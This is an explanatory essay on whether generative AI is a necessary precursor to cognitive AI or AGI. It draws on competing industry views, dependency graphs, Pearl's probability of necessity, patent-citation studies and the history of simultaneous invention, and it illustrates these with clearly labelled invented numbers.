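# Does generative AI have to come before more advanced cognitive AI? The argument from technological sequence

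## The claim that generative AI comes first, and the terms it uses

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video after training on very large collections of such material, most of it made by people. They include image generators and chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some people regard generative AI as an "upstream technology", a stage that machine intelligence has to pass through before anything with broader mental abilities can exist. If they are right, the order in which these technologies appeared was no accident. The phrase has no known original source in this sense, and it covers a range of claims, from nearly trivial to very strong.

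People who want to build the later stage often call it "cognitive AI", and they disagree about whether generative AI has to come first. *Cognition is All You Need* (Spivack, Douglas and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from the company Mindcorp, calls large language models (the text-generating models inside chatbots) "an essential enabling technology" without which cognitive AI can neither emerge nor function. It argues that the models of early 2024 were already good enough, so investors should now fund a second layer of software on top of them for planning, memory and reasoning. Peter Voss, who runs the company Aigo and helped to coin the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 2002, also wants cognitive AI, but with no language model at its core. In *Cognitive AI vs Statistical AI*, he calls the whole statistical approach, including generative AI, a dead end. Both companies had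 a product of the kind they recommend.

In *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*, Voss bases his argument on the letters of "GPT". The models are generative, so they make things up. They are pretrained, so their knowledge stays frozen until the next expensive round of training. And they are transformers, a design that he thinks ties them to training in bulk. If he is right on all three points, a language model alone will not amount to AGI, which Spivack and colleagues also believe. So does Ben Goertzel, who, like Voss, helped coin the term. Mindplex's *Could generative AI be on the right path to AGI?* (2025) reports his comparison with music, in which a model that had heard only music from before 1900 would not invent progressive jazz. These are all reasons to think that generative AI is not enough for AGI, but they don't show that AGI can be built without it.

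Voss says less about whether generative AI is needed, and some of what he says gives some support to the view that it is. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) write that carefully checked answers from language models could be extremely valuable in training an AGI, because such a system will need a great deal of general knowledge. In *Concepts is All You Need* (2023), they expect language models to help in the same way with their own system, alongside resources such as Wikipedia. Both papers describe a useful tool, but a builder could presumably do without it if given more time.

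The existence of Aigo's system does not yet prove the point. In August 2023 Voss and Jovanović gave it and two chatbots the same 419 short factual statements, then asked each 737 questions. Aigo's system answered 88.89% correctly, Claude 2 answered 35.33%, and GPT-4 scored below 1%. The test covered only the learning of new facts in conversation, in which the testers' own product specialises, and both chatbots are now three years old. Aigo's system also still contained handwritten rules that its makers wanted to remove. In *The Secret is Out*, a later account of the rebuilt version, Voss puts its language and reasoning at roughly the level of a three- or four-year-old child. He thinks about 50 more staff could bring it to adult level in 18 to 24 months.

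### Generative models, classifiers and reinforcement learning

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data well enough to produce new samples from it. This distribution, written *p(x)*, assigns a probability to every possible item of data *x*, such as a sentence or a photograph. The probability is relatively high for items that resemble the training data and extremely low for gibberish or static.

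Language models learn this distribution one piece at a time. They cut a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and rely on the fact that the probability of the whole text is a product of simpler probabilities:

*p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)*

Each factor is the probability of the next token given everything before it. Suppose the training text has ten sentences beginning "The kettle is", and the next word is "hot" in six of them, "empty" in three and "blue" in one. Before training, a model with only these three words in its vocabulary might give each a probability of 1/3. Its penalty on each sentence is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the actual next word, so its average penalty starts at ln 3, or about 1.10. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower that average. The lowest possible value is about 0.90, which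 the model reaches only by assigning the true frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To write, the system picks a word at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Voss puts the training text of current models at ten trillion words or more.

Many image generators use a different method called diffusion. Developers add random noise to pictures and train the model to remove a little of it. The finished model makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step.

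A classifier learns something narrower, *p(y | x)*, the probability of a label *y* given an item *x*. A spam filter has to separate spam from other email, and it may do this from a few telltale words without being able to write an email. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because each prediction a language model makes is also a choice among labels, namely the words in its vocabulary. A language model differs in that its predictions can be multiplied together to give the probability of a whole text, and a program can use them to generate new texts.

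Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, without needing examples to imitate. The system acts, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. A chess program can learn this way from the results of its own games. Reinforcement learning can also start from a model that has already learned to predict text. If trainers reward the kettle model only for true statements, and the kettle is empty, the probability of "empty" can climb from 0.3 to nearly 1, even though "hot" was more common in the training text.

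Today's leading systems combine the two. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes how they are usually built. Developers first pretrain a large model to predict a huge body of mostly human-made data. They then train it further in several rounds, some of which use reinforcement learning, and freeze its internal numbers. In use, the model writes out intermediate reasoning, retrieves documents and calls on other software. Pretraining used to take most of the computing power, but over the past year, according to the report, the later stages have begun to match and overtake it.

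"Generative AI" is now a slightly misleading name for systems whose training relies so heavily on trial and reward. That doesn't mean pretraining has become dispensable, because the amount of computing a stage uses doesn't determine whether it is necessary or how easily it could be replaced.

### What counts as cognitive AI

The available definitions differ in ways that bias the answer. Spivack and colleagues define cognitive AI partly by how it is built. The second of their 18 requirements is that the system must use one or more large language models, or some other probabilistic model of similar power and generality. Cognitive AI therefore needs something very like generative AI by definition, and a machine without such a component would not qualify even if it outperformed every human professional. This makes the word "essential" weaker evidence about what advanced AI needs in practice.

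Voss says AGI must learn incrementally, in real time and by itself to do any cognitive task that a competent human can, and do it reliably. He uses "Cognitive AI" for the approach that supplies these abilities. This definition of AGI excludes a model that stays frozen after training, but allows a system that starts with pretraining and keeps learning afterwards. Voss thinks the training method itself forbids this, but engineers can update a neural network one example at a time. The serious difficulty, which he and Jovanović also raise, is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new learning to overwrite old. It is a hard research problem, but it does not yet show that such a system is impossible.

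A third definition, based on function, appears in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026), which describes cognitive AI as the attempt to combine perception, memory, reasoning, learning, action and self-monitoring in one system that keeps an internal state and revises its beliefs with experience. The paper groups the shortcomings of present systems into five categories: keeping a persistent state, pursuing goals, monitoring oneself, interacting with an environment, and learning and adapting.

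Genewein and colleagues call a system an AGI if it performs at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, however it does so. One of those colleagues, Shane Legg, coined the term with Voss and Goertzel, so two of the three people who coined it now use it for different things.

A fair test of the claim needs a definition of cognitive AI that doesn't specify how the system is built but requires more than good answers to isolated questions. Here, "cognitive AI" therefore means systems that learn continually, remember, plan and act competently across unfamiliar tasks, and "AGI" means a system that reaches the level set by Genewein and colleagues.

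Today's systems probably do not meet the working definition of advanced cognitive AI, or do not fully meet it. They can plan and act, and Genewein and colleagues mention one project that moved a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But they also report a fairly broad consensus that current methods fall short of AGI, partly because they lack continual learning, and Akinrele and colleagues find that memory is still mostly outside the model. Some readers will think this too strict. If they are right, generative AI has already led to advanced cognitive AI, and the only remaining question is whether another route was possible.

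### The argument in four premises

No single author seems to set out the whole case for generative AI as a necessary stage. Its parts fit together roughly as follows.

1. Complex technologies depend on earlier ones.
2. General cognition needs a predictive model of the world.
3. The only workable way to get such a model is to train on human-made data.
4. The money, chips and tools for later systems come from generative AI.

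Therefore, generative AI must come before cognitive AI.

Few people will dispute the weak form of the first premise, since a chatbot plainly needs computers, but it leaves open which earlier technologies a later one depends on. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a much stronger form, that technologies arrive in a largely fixed order. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, arranges the history of the field as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 to the transformer in 2017 and chatbots in 2022. The essay's open question is which common ancestor AGI and language models will turn out to share. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a critic of language models, expects AGI to come from deep learning by another branch. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a harsher critic, expects a mixture of deep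 learning and something else. Both can accept the first premise, because on their view generative AI is on a different branch from AGI and doesn't have to come first.

The argument depends mostly on its second and third premises. If both are true, every cognitive system will contain a model that somebody trained on human-made data. That is a substantial conclusion, but it only makes a generative model a necessary component. The argument omits the further step needed to show that generative AI, meaning the large systems and the industry around them, must come first. A model that predicts what will happen when a robot pushes a cup doesn't need to be able to write essays, and a laboratory could train a text predictor without ever selling a chatbot.

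The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has defended something close to the third premise. Voss's best-known objection to it is that a child learns language and reasoning from a few million words, while a language model requires trillions. But the child's words also come from people, and about half of Voss's twelve-person team designs the lessons that his own system learns from. His project is therefore compatible with the premise as worded, but it challenges the assumption that learning from human-made material requires training a very large generative model on a very large amount of it.

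The fourth premise is a claim about resources, and *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a good reason to take it seriously. About five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and the essay attributes most of that time to scaling up. Because that work is now done, a laboratory that discovered a different approach in 2030 could quickly give it as much computing power as it needed. Even a successor with no generative component would then depend on data centres built for generative AI. But another profitable use of the same chips might have funded those data centres instead. The fourth premise can therefore show that generative AI provides resources for later systems, but not that they required it.

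### Four versions of the conclusion

"Must come first" can mean at least four things, and much of the confusion comes from arguing for one and concluding another.

The weakest version of the claim is that generative AI arrived before cognitive AI, which is bound to be true if cognitive AI does not exist yet. Akinrele and colleagues tabulate the sequence, with generative AI in the late 2010s and early 2020s, agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with tools) from 2024, and cognitive AI still emerging. Their table begins with the rule-based programs of the 1950s to 1980s, but few people would conclude from this order that ChatGPT could not have existed without expert systems. Voss and Jovanović use a similar timeline, the "three waves" drawn up by the American defence research agency DARPA: hand-written rules, then statistical learning, then systems that adapt to context. They put generative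 AI in the second wave and cognitive AI in the third, but deny that the third has to be built out of the second. Both sides use much the same chronology, so it does not show whether cognitive AI depends on generative AI.

Acceleration is the claim that cognitive AI will arrive sooner because generative AI came first. Voss's remarks about training material support this version. The Effective Altruism Forum post *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* rejects even this claim as far as research is concerned. It lists six problems (hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability) and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That seems too strong, since Akinrele and colleagues credit recent memory systems, several of them built around language models, with substantial gains in retention and in work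 over long tasks, even though the memory stays external. A better objection to acceleration is that generative AI may also have slowed work on rival approaches. Voss and Jovanović complain that its success has filled the field with statisticians and drawn funding towards impressive demonstrations. Generative AI could provide useful tools for rival approaches while also reducing their funding, so its net effect could be to speed up cognitive AI or to delay it.

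Practical necessity is the stronger claim that no other route would have reached cognitive AI with the knowledge, money and time people could realistically have had. Voss and Jovanović acknowledge that decades of work on cognitive architectures, which are programs designed around a theory of the whole mind, have produced nothing that industry widely adopted. A defender of practical necessity will count that as a long run of failures, while Voss and Jovanović blame thin funding, inefficient modular designs and the lack of a deep theory of learning. The evidence is hard to interpret because an approach that cannot work and one that was never properly funded would have left much the same record.

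Strict necessity is the claim that no route leads to cognitive AI without generative AI. A single working counterexample would refute it, but Aigo's system is not one at its present level. The absence of a counterexample is still weak support for the claim, especially while cognitive AI does not yet exist or its existence is disputed. Defenders of strict necessity need an argument that every alternative must fail. Spivack and colleagues write the requirement into their definition instead of giving such an argument, and the definition still allows a similarly powerful alternative to the language model.

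## What it means for one technology to be upstream of another

One technology is upstream of another if the second draws on it as a component, a tool, a source of knowledge or a source of money. It is a prerequisite only if the second cannot be developed without it. Just as most rivers keep flowing when one tributary dries up, a technology can often be developed without one of those upstream of it. Every prerequisite is therefore upstream, at least indirectly, but many upstream technologies are not prerequisites.

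### Four kinds of dependence

A component is a part of the finished product. A smartphone contains chips, a radio and an operating system, all of which existed before anyone combined them in a phone. In *The mathematical structure of innovation*, Fink and Teimouri (2019) model invention as the repeated combination of existing components. Once a combination works reliably, inventors can treat it as a single new component, because the whole is then easier to get than the separate parts. Each new component also widens the choice, since ten components allow 1,023 different selections of one or more and eleven allow 2,047.

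A tool helps make a product without becoming part of it. A photolithography machine uses light to print circuits onto the silicon chips in a phone, but no part of the machine is in the phone. Knowledge can pass from one technology to another even when no hardware does. The Wright brothers learned to control an aircraft by flying gliders, then applied the lessons to a powered aeroplane. Money is the most indirect link. People who bought graphics chips to play video games paid for much of the development of the hardware that researchers later used to train neural networks.

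Generative AI could be upstream of cognitive AI in all four ways. Spivack and colleagues want a language model as a component of the finished system. Voss and Jovanović expect to use one as a tool for preparing training material. Researchers could also apply what they learned from training very large networks to non-generative systems, and they could run those systems in data centres paid for with chatbot revenue.

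Component dependence only ties a component to a particular design, although it looks like the strictest of the four. A piston engine needs pistons, but the Wankel engine, which also burns fuel, uses a spinning rotor instead. Similarly, a system designed around a language model needs one. Defining cognitive AI by its parts therefore leaves open whether something else could do the language model's job.

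A tool can be much harder to replace than a component. The Dutch company ASML has a de facto monopoly on advanced photolithography, and several people in chip manufacturing told Nielsen (2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*) that its advantage is enormous and surprisingly hard to copy. Nielsen doesn't doubt that somebody could copy it, but he thinks this might take well over a decade, perhaps several decades. A chipmaker that lost access to the machines tomorrow could reasonably call them indispensable, but somebody planning for the next fifty years could not. Whatever the kind of dependence, how badly one technology depends on another is mostly determined by how long it would take to develop substitutes.

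### The deletion test

Technology A is a prerequisite of technology B if B could not be developed without A. Determining this requires knowing the possible ways to develop B, including those nobody has tried.

*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025), a paper that draws on the economist W. Brian Arthur, describes the state of technology at any time as a graph of dependencies among component technologies and scientific principles. It also allows for a hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several points at once. Unlike ordinary arrows, these can show whether a technology needs all of its inputs together (AND) or just any one of them (OR).

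Take a small invented graph. Computers, human-made data, robots and a method for continual learning are available at the start. The other technologies have these requirements:

- Neural networks need computers.
- Generative AI needs neural networks AND human-made data.
- A world model, which predicts how the environment changes, needs generative AI OR (neural networks AND robots).
- Cognitive AI needs a world model AND the method for continual learning.

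The set of reachable technologies starts with those available and grows by adding any technology whose requirements are already in the set, until no more qualify. With nothing deleted, the set includes everything in the graph. If generative AI is deleted, neural networks and robots still yield a world model, so cognitive AI remains reachable and generative AI is not a prerequisite. Deleting neural networks blocks both routes to the world model, so in this graph they are a prerequisite of cognitive AI, as are computers.

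To put the same definition in symbols, let *R(G)* be the set of technologies reachable in graph *G*, and let *G − A* be the graph without A. Then A is a prerequisite of B if B is in *R(G)* but not in *R(G − A)*.

A historian could easily mistake the route engineers took for the only possible one. Suppose engineers build the world model out of generative AI because it is ready sooner. The project's record will then show a single chain from computers to generative AI to cognitive AI. Removing any link breaks that chain, but only because the record leaves out alternatives such as the robots.

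The result depends on the graph. If the robot route doesn't work, the OR disappears and generative AI becomes a prerequisite. Two people can accept the test and still disagree about whether that route belongs in the graph, and drawing the graph more neatly won't settle the disagreement. Forecasts built from lists of prerequisites have the same weakness, since a plain list can't represent an OR.

The two people also have to agree on what they are deleting. A robot's world model may be a generative model, so deleting every generative model could also rule out reaching cognitive AI through robotics. Deleting only generative AI leaves that route open. The claim that generative AI must come first is true only if this narrower deletion would still prevent cognitive AI.

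The graph also leaves out time, so a route that takes five years counts the same as one that takes five thousand. We can test for practical necessity by removing the routes that nobody could realistically afford or complete in time, then deleting A and checking whether any route to B remains. We can test for acceleration by comparing when B would arrive with A and when it would arrive without A.

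### Technology coupling

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a looser relation in his book *Superintelligence*. He calls two technologies coupled when their timing is predictably linked, so that developing one strongly tends to bring about the other. The second may be a precursor that developers have to build first, or an application or next step so obvious that somebody is bound to pursue it.

Bostrom's main example is whole brain emulation, which means making a working digital copy of a particular person's brain. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he describes how engineers would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with microscopes. Software would then extract a map of the connections between neurons, and a supercomputer would run the map together with models of how each type of neuron behaves. This would take very sophisticated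 equipment but no deep new theory. Long before it worked, however, researchers would learn a good deal from the scans and models about how brains compute. Bostrom expects the effort would probably contribute to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from the brain without copying it faithfully.

In this example, neither technology is a prerequisite for the other. An emulation project could in principle finish without anyone building a neuromorphic AI, and ordinary neuroscience could supply the ideas for neuromorphic AI without an emulation project. Coupling depends on what people are likely to do with the knowledge they gain.

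Bostrom cared about this because he thought neuromorphic AI was probably the more dangerous technology. People who funded emulation in the hope of a safer outcome might then get the worst one. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of that part of the book, lists not being worried about neuromorphic AI as a reason to favour promoting emulation. Bostrom called the strength of the coupling debatable.

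A prerequisite can exist for a long time before the technology that depends on it. People had wheels and luggage for thousands of years before wheeled suitcases appeared in the 1970s.

For generative AI, coupling could work in two ways. Laboratories that aim at cognitive AI might nearly always produce chatbots on the way, because a half-finished system that can write is easy to sell. Or chatbots might lead quickly to cognitive AI because adding memory and planning to them is the obvious next step, which is roughly what Spivack and colleagues tell investors. In either case, the appearance of generative AI would be a good sign that cognitive AI was coming, but a robot route could still work.

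### Upstream in the patent record

Economists measure another version of "upstream", and they can do so without knowing how any of the technologies work. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation network*, asked whether patenting in some fields predicts later patenting in others. They used 1.8 million US patents that inventors had applied for between 1975 and 2004. Each patent cites earlier ones on which it builds. From the citations of 1975–1994 they worked out how heavily each field drew on every other field, and how long the ideas took to travel. They then combined this map with the number of recent patents in each upstream field to predict how much patenting there should be after 1994:

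*P̂(j, t) = Σₖ Σₐ CiteFlow(j → k, a) · P(k, t − a)*

Here *P̂(j, t)* is the predicted patenting in field *j* in year *t*, and *P(k, t − a)* is the number of patents in another field *k* from *a* years earlier. *CiteFlow* is the past rate at which patents in field *j* cited patents in field *k* that were *a* years old. The sums cover all other fields and every delay from one to ten years. As a hypothetical example, suppose coating patents had cited three-year-old chemical patents at a rate of 0.1 per chemical patent. Then 1,000 chemical patents from 1994 would add 100 to the prediction for coatings in 1997.

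Across 36 broad fields, a 10% higher prediction went with about 8% more actual patents, and the predictions accounted for about 55% of the variation in patenting between 1995 and 2004. Part of this could reflect large fields staying large, so Acemoglu and colleagues removed each field's average level and any changes that affected all fields in the same year. A 10% higher prediction still went with about 8.5% more patents, but the predictions now explained only 14% of the variation. When they split the patents more finely, into 353 classes, the figure fell to between 3% and 4%.

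One of their comparisons illustrates the pattern. Patenting in coatings and in nuclear and X-ray technology ran at similar rates in 1975–1984. Nuclear and X-ray patents drew about a quarter of their outside knowledge from electrical measuring and testing, while coatings patents drew a similar share from a group of miscellaneous chemical technologies. Over the next ten years, patenting grew considerably faster in the chemical group than in electrical measuring and testing. After 1995, patenting in coatings grew twice as much as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

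To test whether neighbouring fields just grow at the same time, or whether downstream demand drives growth in upstream fields, Acemoglu and colleagues also ran the prediction in reverse, from downstream fields to upstream ones. They found that flows from upstream to downstream played the central role. Most of the relationship came from the ten classes that each class had cited most, which fits the idea that a technology builds on a few neighbours and draws little from the general stock of knowledge.

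The study is good evidence that upstream fields matter, but it can't identify a prerequisite. A citation records what the inventor built on, not what the inventor would have used instead. The results held when the economists dropped any one of the 36 fields, although they did depend on including at least some of the computing and communications fields. Dropping a field removes it only from the dataset, though, and the inventors had still been able to use it. The economists also leave it to later research whether large leaps follow the same pattern as ordinary patents, and cognitive AI would presumably count as a large leap.

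Upstream relations of this statistical kind can also be circular. *Technology networks* (Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues, 2018) links one field to another if patents in the first precede patents in the second, within the same region, more often than chance would predict. Its results are compatible with a growing cluster of fields that all benefit from one another. Two fields can help each other in this way for decades, but they could not be prerequisites for each other, because then neither could have started.

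### The probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a measure that comes closer to the deletion test, because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity (PN) as the probability that an event *y* would not have occurred without *x*, given that both did in fact occur:

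*PN = P(y would be false if x were false | x and y are both true)*

Suppose someone takes an aspirin and their headache goes away. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the headache would have stayed without the aspirin. The probability of sufficiency applies to someone who took no aspirin and still has a headache, and is the probability that an aspirin would have cured it. Critics who say that language models alone will never amount to AGI are denying sufficiency.

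Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the aspirin, so PN has to come from comparing groups. Imagine a trial that assigns aspirin at random, in which 80% of the people who take it recover within an hour, against 40% of the others. Assume also that aspirin never prolongs a headache that would otherwise have cleared. Tian and Pearl show that in these circumstances

*PN = [P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x)*

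where *x′* means that *x* did not happen. Here that gives (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.5, so half of the people who took an aspirin and recovered would have recovered anyway. If aspirin might prolong some headaches, the trial no longer fixes the value and only confines it to between 0.5 and 0.75. Courts have often relied on a similar calculation. They have held a defendant responsible when an exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease, which implies a PN above one half as long as nothing else distorts the comparison.

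We have no trial of generative AI, only a single history. Tian and Pearl prove that when a third factor may have influenced both *x* and *y*, observational records alone leave PN anywhere between 0 and 1. Cheap chips and eager investors are fairly obvious examples of such a factor, since they would speed up both generative AI and cognitive AI. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows this range by using partial knowledge of what causes what, but someone must first have that knowledge. For AI, that would include knowing which other routes work and how quickly.

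PN also depends on how one describes the outcome. If generative AI is a prerequisite of cognitive AI, the PN is 1, because cognitive AI could never have occurred without it. But a PN close to 1 does not establish a prerequisite, since "cognitive AI by 2040" might have a PN of nearly 1 only because every other route takes a century.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much coming first, helping and being necessary can differ. Generative AI takes 10 years on average, and cognitive AI built on it takes another 20 on average. Meanwhile, researchers pursue a route to cognitive AI that doesn't use generative AI. This route takes 90 years on average, and generative AI neither speeds it up nor slows it down. The waiting times are exponential, so the chance of success in the coming year doesn't depend on how long people have already been trying.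 Each rate is one divided by the average wait, which gives 1/10, 1/20 and 1/90 per year.

When two exponential waits run at the same time, the average time until the first one ends is 1 divided by the sum of their rates. The chance that a given wait ends first is its rate divided by that sum.

At the start, either generative AI or cognitive AI by the independent route could arrive first. Their rates add up to 1/10 + 1/90 = 1/9 per year, so the first of them arrives after 9 years on average. The probability that cognitive AI arrives before any generative AI exists is (1/90) ÷ (1/9), or 10%.

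In the other 90% of runs, generative AI arrives first, and cognitive AI can then come by either route. The combined rate is now 1/20 + 1/90 = 11/180 per year, so the average further wait is 180/11, or about 16.4 years. In these runs, cognitive AI comes by the independent route with probability (1/90) ÷ (11/180) = 2/11 and by the generative route with probability 9/11.

| How cognitive AI arrives | Calculation | Share of runs |
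|---|---|---|
| Before any generative AI | 1/10 | 10% |
| After generative AI, but independently of it | 9/10 × 2/11 | about 16% |
| Through generative AI | 9/10 × 9/11 | about 74% |

The average wait for cognitive AI is 9 + 0.9 × 16.4, or about 24 years. Without generative AI, it would be 90 years. Generative AI comes first in nine runs out of ten and shortens the average wait by about 66 years, but it is not a prerequisite, because cognitive AI still arrives without it. This holds even for the 74% of runs in which engineers build cognitive AI directly on generative AI.

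We can use the same numbers to calculate a probability of necessity for any deadline. Let *x* mean that generative AI is possible, and let *y* mean that cognitive AI arrives by the deadline. The formula from the aspirin trial applies exactly, because removing generative AI from the model changes nothing else and cannot make cognitive AI arrive earlier.

| Deadline | Cognitive AI by then, with generative AI possible | Cognitive AI by then, without it | PN |
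|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 52% | 20% | 0.62 |
| 50 years | 91% | 43% | 0.53 |
| 100 years | 99.6% | 67% | 0.33 |
| 200 years | over 99.9% | 89% | 0.11 |

With no deadline, PN is zero. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the model and still give very different answers about whether generative AI was necessary, because one cares about the next 20 years and the other about the next 200. Many arguments about the real case may arise this way, since people rarely name a date.

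The model's least realistic assumption is probably that generative AI doesn't affect the other route. Voss and Jovanović complain that it has drawn away funding. If they are right, and the independent route slows to an average of 180 years once generative AI exists, the average wait for cognitive AI rises only from about 24 years to about 25, because most runs go through generative AI anyway. But suppose no amount of further work can turn generative AI into cognitive AI either, as Voss believes. Generative AI still comes first in 90% of runs, but the average wait for cognitive AI is then 9 + 0.9 × 180 = 171 years, nearly twice what it would have been if nobody had invented generative AI.

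## Whether technologies arrive in a fixed order

Nobody can list every possible route to cognitive AI, so we can look to history for evidence. If societies have always developed technologies in the same order, we have some reason to expect a fixed order in AI too. If the order has varied, anyone who says generative AI must come first has to argue from facts about AI itself.

Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, gave the classic defence of a fixed order. Karl Marx had argued that the hand-mill produced feudal society and the steam-mill produced industrial capitalism. Heilbroner argued that the mills came in that order because technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". On his view, no society can reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, the hydroelectric plant before the steam-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. He limited this claim to technologies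 of production and to societies that want to develop them. He also distinguished inventing a machine from putting it to use, since Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy in antiquity and no steam-mill followed for well over a thousand years.

Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence for a fixed order. Different people often make the same invention at about the same time, as they would if everyone were working along a single frontier. Technology also seems to make no sudden leaps, since nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. Finally, its general direction looks predictable, and he thought many scientists would be willing to forecast what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

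He also gave two underlying reasons. The first is that people can't build far beyond what they know, and knowledge accumulates gradually. The second is that they need what he called material competence, meaning skilled trades, good tools and industries that can supply the parts. James Watt knew what steam could do, but he and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder because large iron cylinders were hard to cast accurately. Charles Babbage designed his mechanical calculator before the industries of his time could support such a machine. Such industries need capital, which, like knowledge, builds up slowly.

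Heilbroner warned that reasoning about sequences can easily lead to *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, the mistake of assuming that one thing caused another because it came first. He knew of no empirical studies of the question and claimed only that the idea deserved some.

His two reasons are sound, but they don't fully support his conclusion. A hydroelectric plant needs good metalwork and some knowledge of electricity, but it doesn't follow that its builders needed a steam engine.

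### Simultaneous invention

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), he also noticed that scholars had been independently discovering this pattern since at least the early nineteenth century. Merton argued that such "multiples" are the rule. John Hedley Brooke summarises him as saying that a discovery with only one discoverer is usually one that others would have made too if the first person hadn't published, and that scientists' anxiety about priority suggests they know this.

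Kevin Kelly makes the fullest popular case for a fixed order in *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants*. Kelly argues that the general idea of an invention is inevitable once the supporting technologies exist, but its particular form is not. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone on the same day in 1876, and historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison. Kelly's best example comes from the Second World War, because secrecy made copying difficult. Six teams of physicists, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, separately found a formula for when a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. Their versions differed in notation and emphasis, and four of the teams treated the formula only as theory.

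A list of coincidences doesn't show how common they are. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews several attempts to measure this. In a 1966 survey, 63% of academic scientists said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. Only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% for a whole project if people were on average halfway through. The two figures are compatible, because a scientist who completes 40 projects at that risk has about a 64% chance of being beaten at least once. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a central database, more than one team independently worked out 2.9% of protein structures. The figure for patents is far lower, since the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes between 1998 and 2014 over who had invented something first, equivalent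 to about 0.02% of the patents it granted from a comparable period.

Clancy uses the higher rates to estimate how long a discovery would be delayed if its discoverer had never lived. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of making the discovery each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody makes it within 20 years. Important problems attract more people, and if that raises the annual chance to 10%, the chance of a 20-year gap falls to 12%. Clancy therefore thinks that losing one discoverer is fairly unlikely to hold up central discoveries but could hold up minor ones. The discoveries most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them.

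Scientists who are isolated from each other also come to know different things, which fits poorly with the idea of a single frontier of knowledge. During the First World War, the titles of scientific papers from the two sides became less alike every year. When the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems.

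Kelly also draws on statistics from the psychologist Dean Simonton, who collected 1,546 cases of invention and counted how many had two independent inventors, how many had three, and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce, and Kelly takes this as a sign that inventors are more or less interchangeable. But a Poisson distribution also includes cases with no inventor. If each invention within reach attracted one successful inventor on average, about 37% would get exactly one, 26% would get two or more, and 37% would get none. The average of one is hypothetical, but the example shows that people in a period with many multiple inventions could also have missed many others within their reach.

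Even if multiples were universal, they wouldn't tell us which earlier technologies an invention needed. Bell and Gray both lived in a world with telegraphs, batteries and a theory of electromagnetism. Comparing them can't show whether the telegraph was indispensable to the telephone, because neither of them had to do without it. Joel Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, a paper on counterfactuals in the history of technology, puts this in terms of probability. Let *T* be a technique and *K* the body of knowledge that its inventors drew on:

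*P(T) = P(T | K) · P(K) + P(T | not K) · P(not K)*

Simultaneous invention is evidence that *P(T | K)*, the probability of inventing technology *T* given knowledge *K*, is high, because several people who had the knowledge succeeded. *K* is a prerequisite only if *P(T | not K)* is zero, and cases in which every inventor had *K* can't show whether it is. Suppose *K* had a 10% chance of emerging, people with it had a 95% chance of inventing *T*, and people without it had a 20% chance. The overall probability of the invention would be only 27.5%, mostly from cases where *K* never emerged, even though the invention would look almost inevitable to anyone who had *K*.

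The many laboratories that released chatbots within a few years of one another were in the same position as Bell and Gray. They had the same chips, the same published research and much the same text from the internet. Their near-simultaneous success suggests that chatbots were ready to be invented, but it can't show that any later technology will need chatbots.

### Small steps and successful forecasts

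Heilbroner's claim that technology makes no leaps has held up better. In an analysis that (Roughly) Daily reprints at length, the writer Brian Potter asked the AI model Claude to estimate the earliest date at which each of 166 major inventions was plausible and the earliest at which it would have been straightforward. For 90% of the inventions, Claude's straightforward date was within 50 years of the real one. This was true of all 60 inventions made after 1900, and three-quarters of those appeared within ten years of the straightforward date. Better materials, parts or machines were the limiting factor far more often than new science.

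Potter calls these figures an AI's best guess, and similar guesses have gone wrong before. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, points out that anyone who says an invention could have come much earlier must show that no missing part, material or manufacturing process held it back. For example, somebody could have made John Loud's 1888 ballpoint pen much sooner, but it worked poorly, and a useful one had to wait for the more precise manufacturing of the 1930s.

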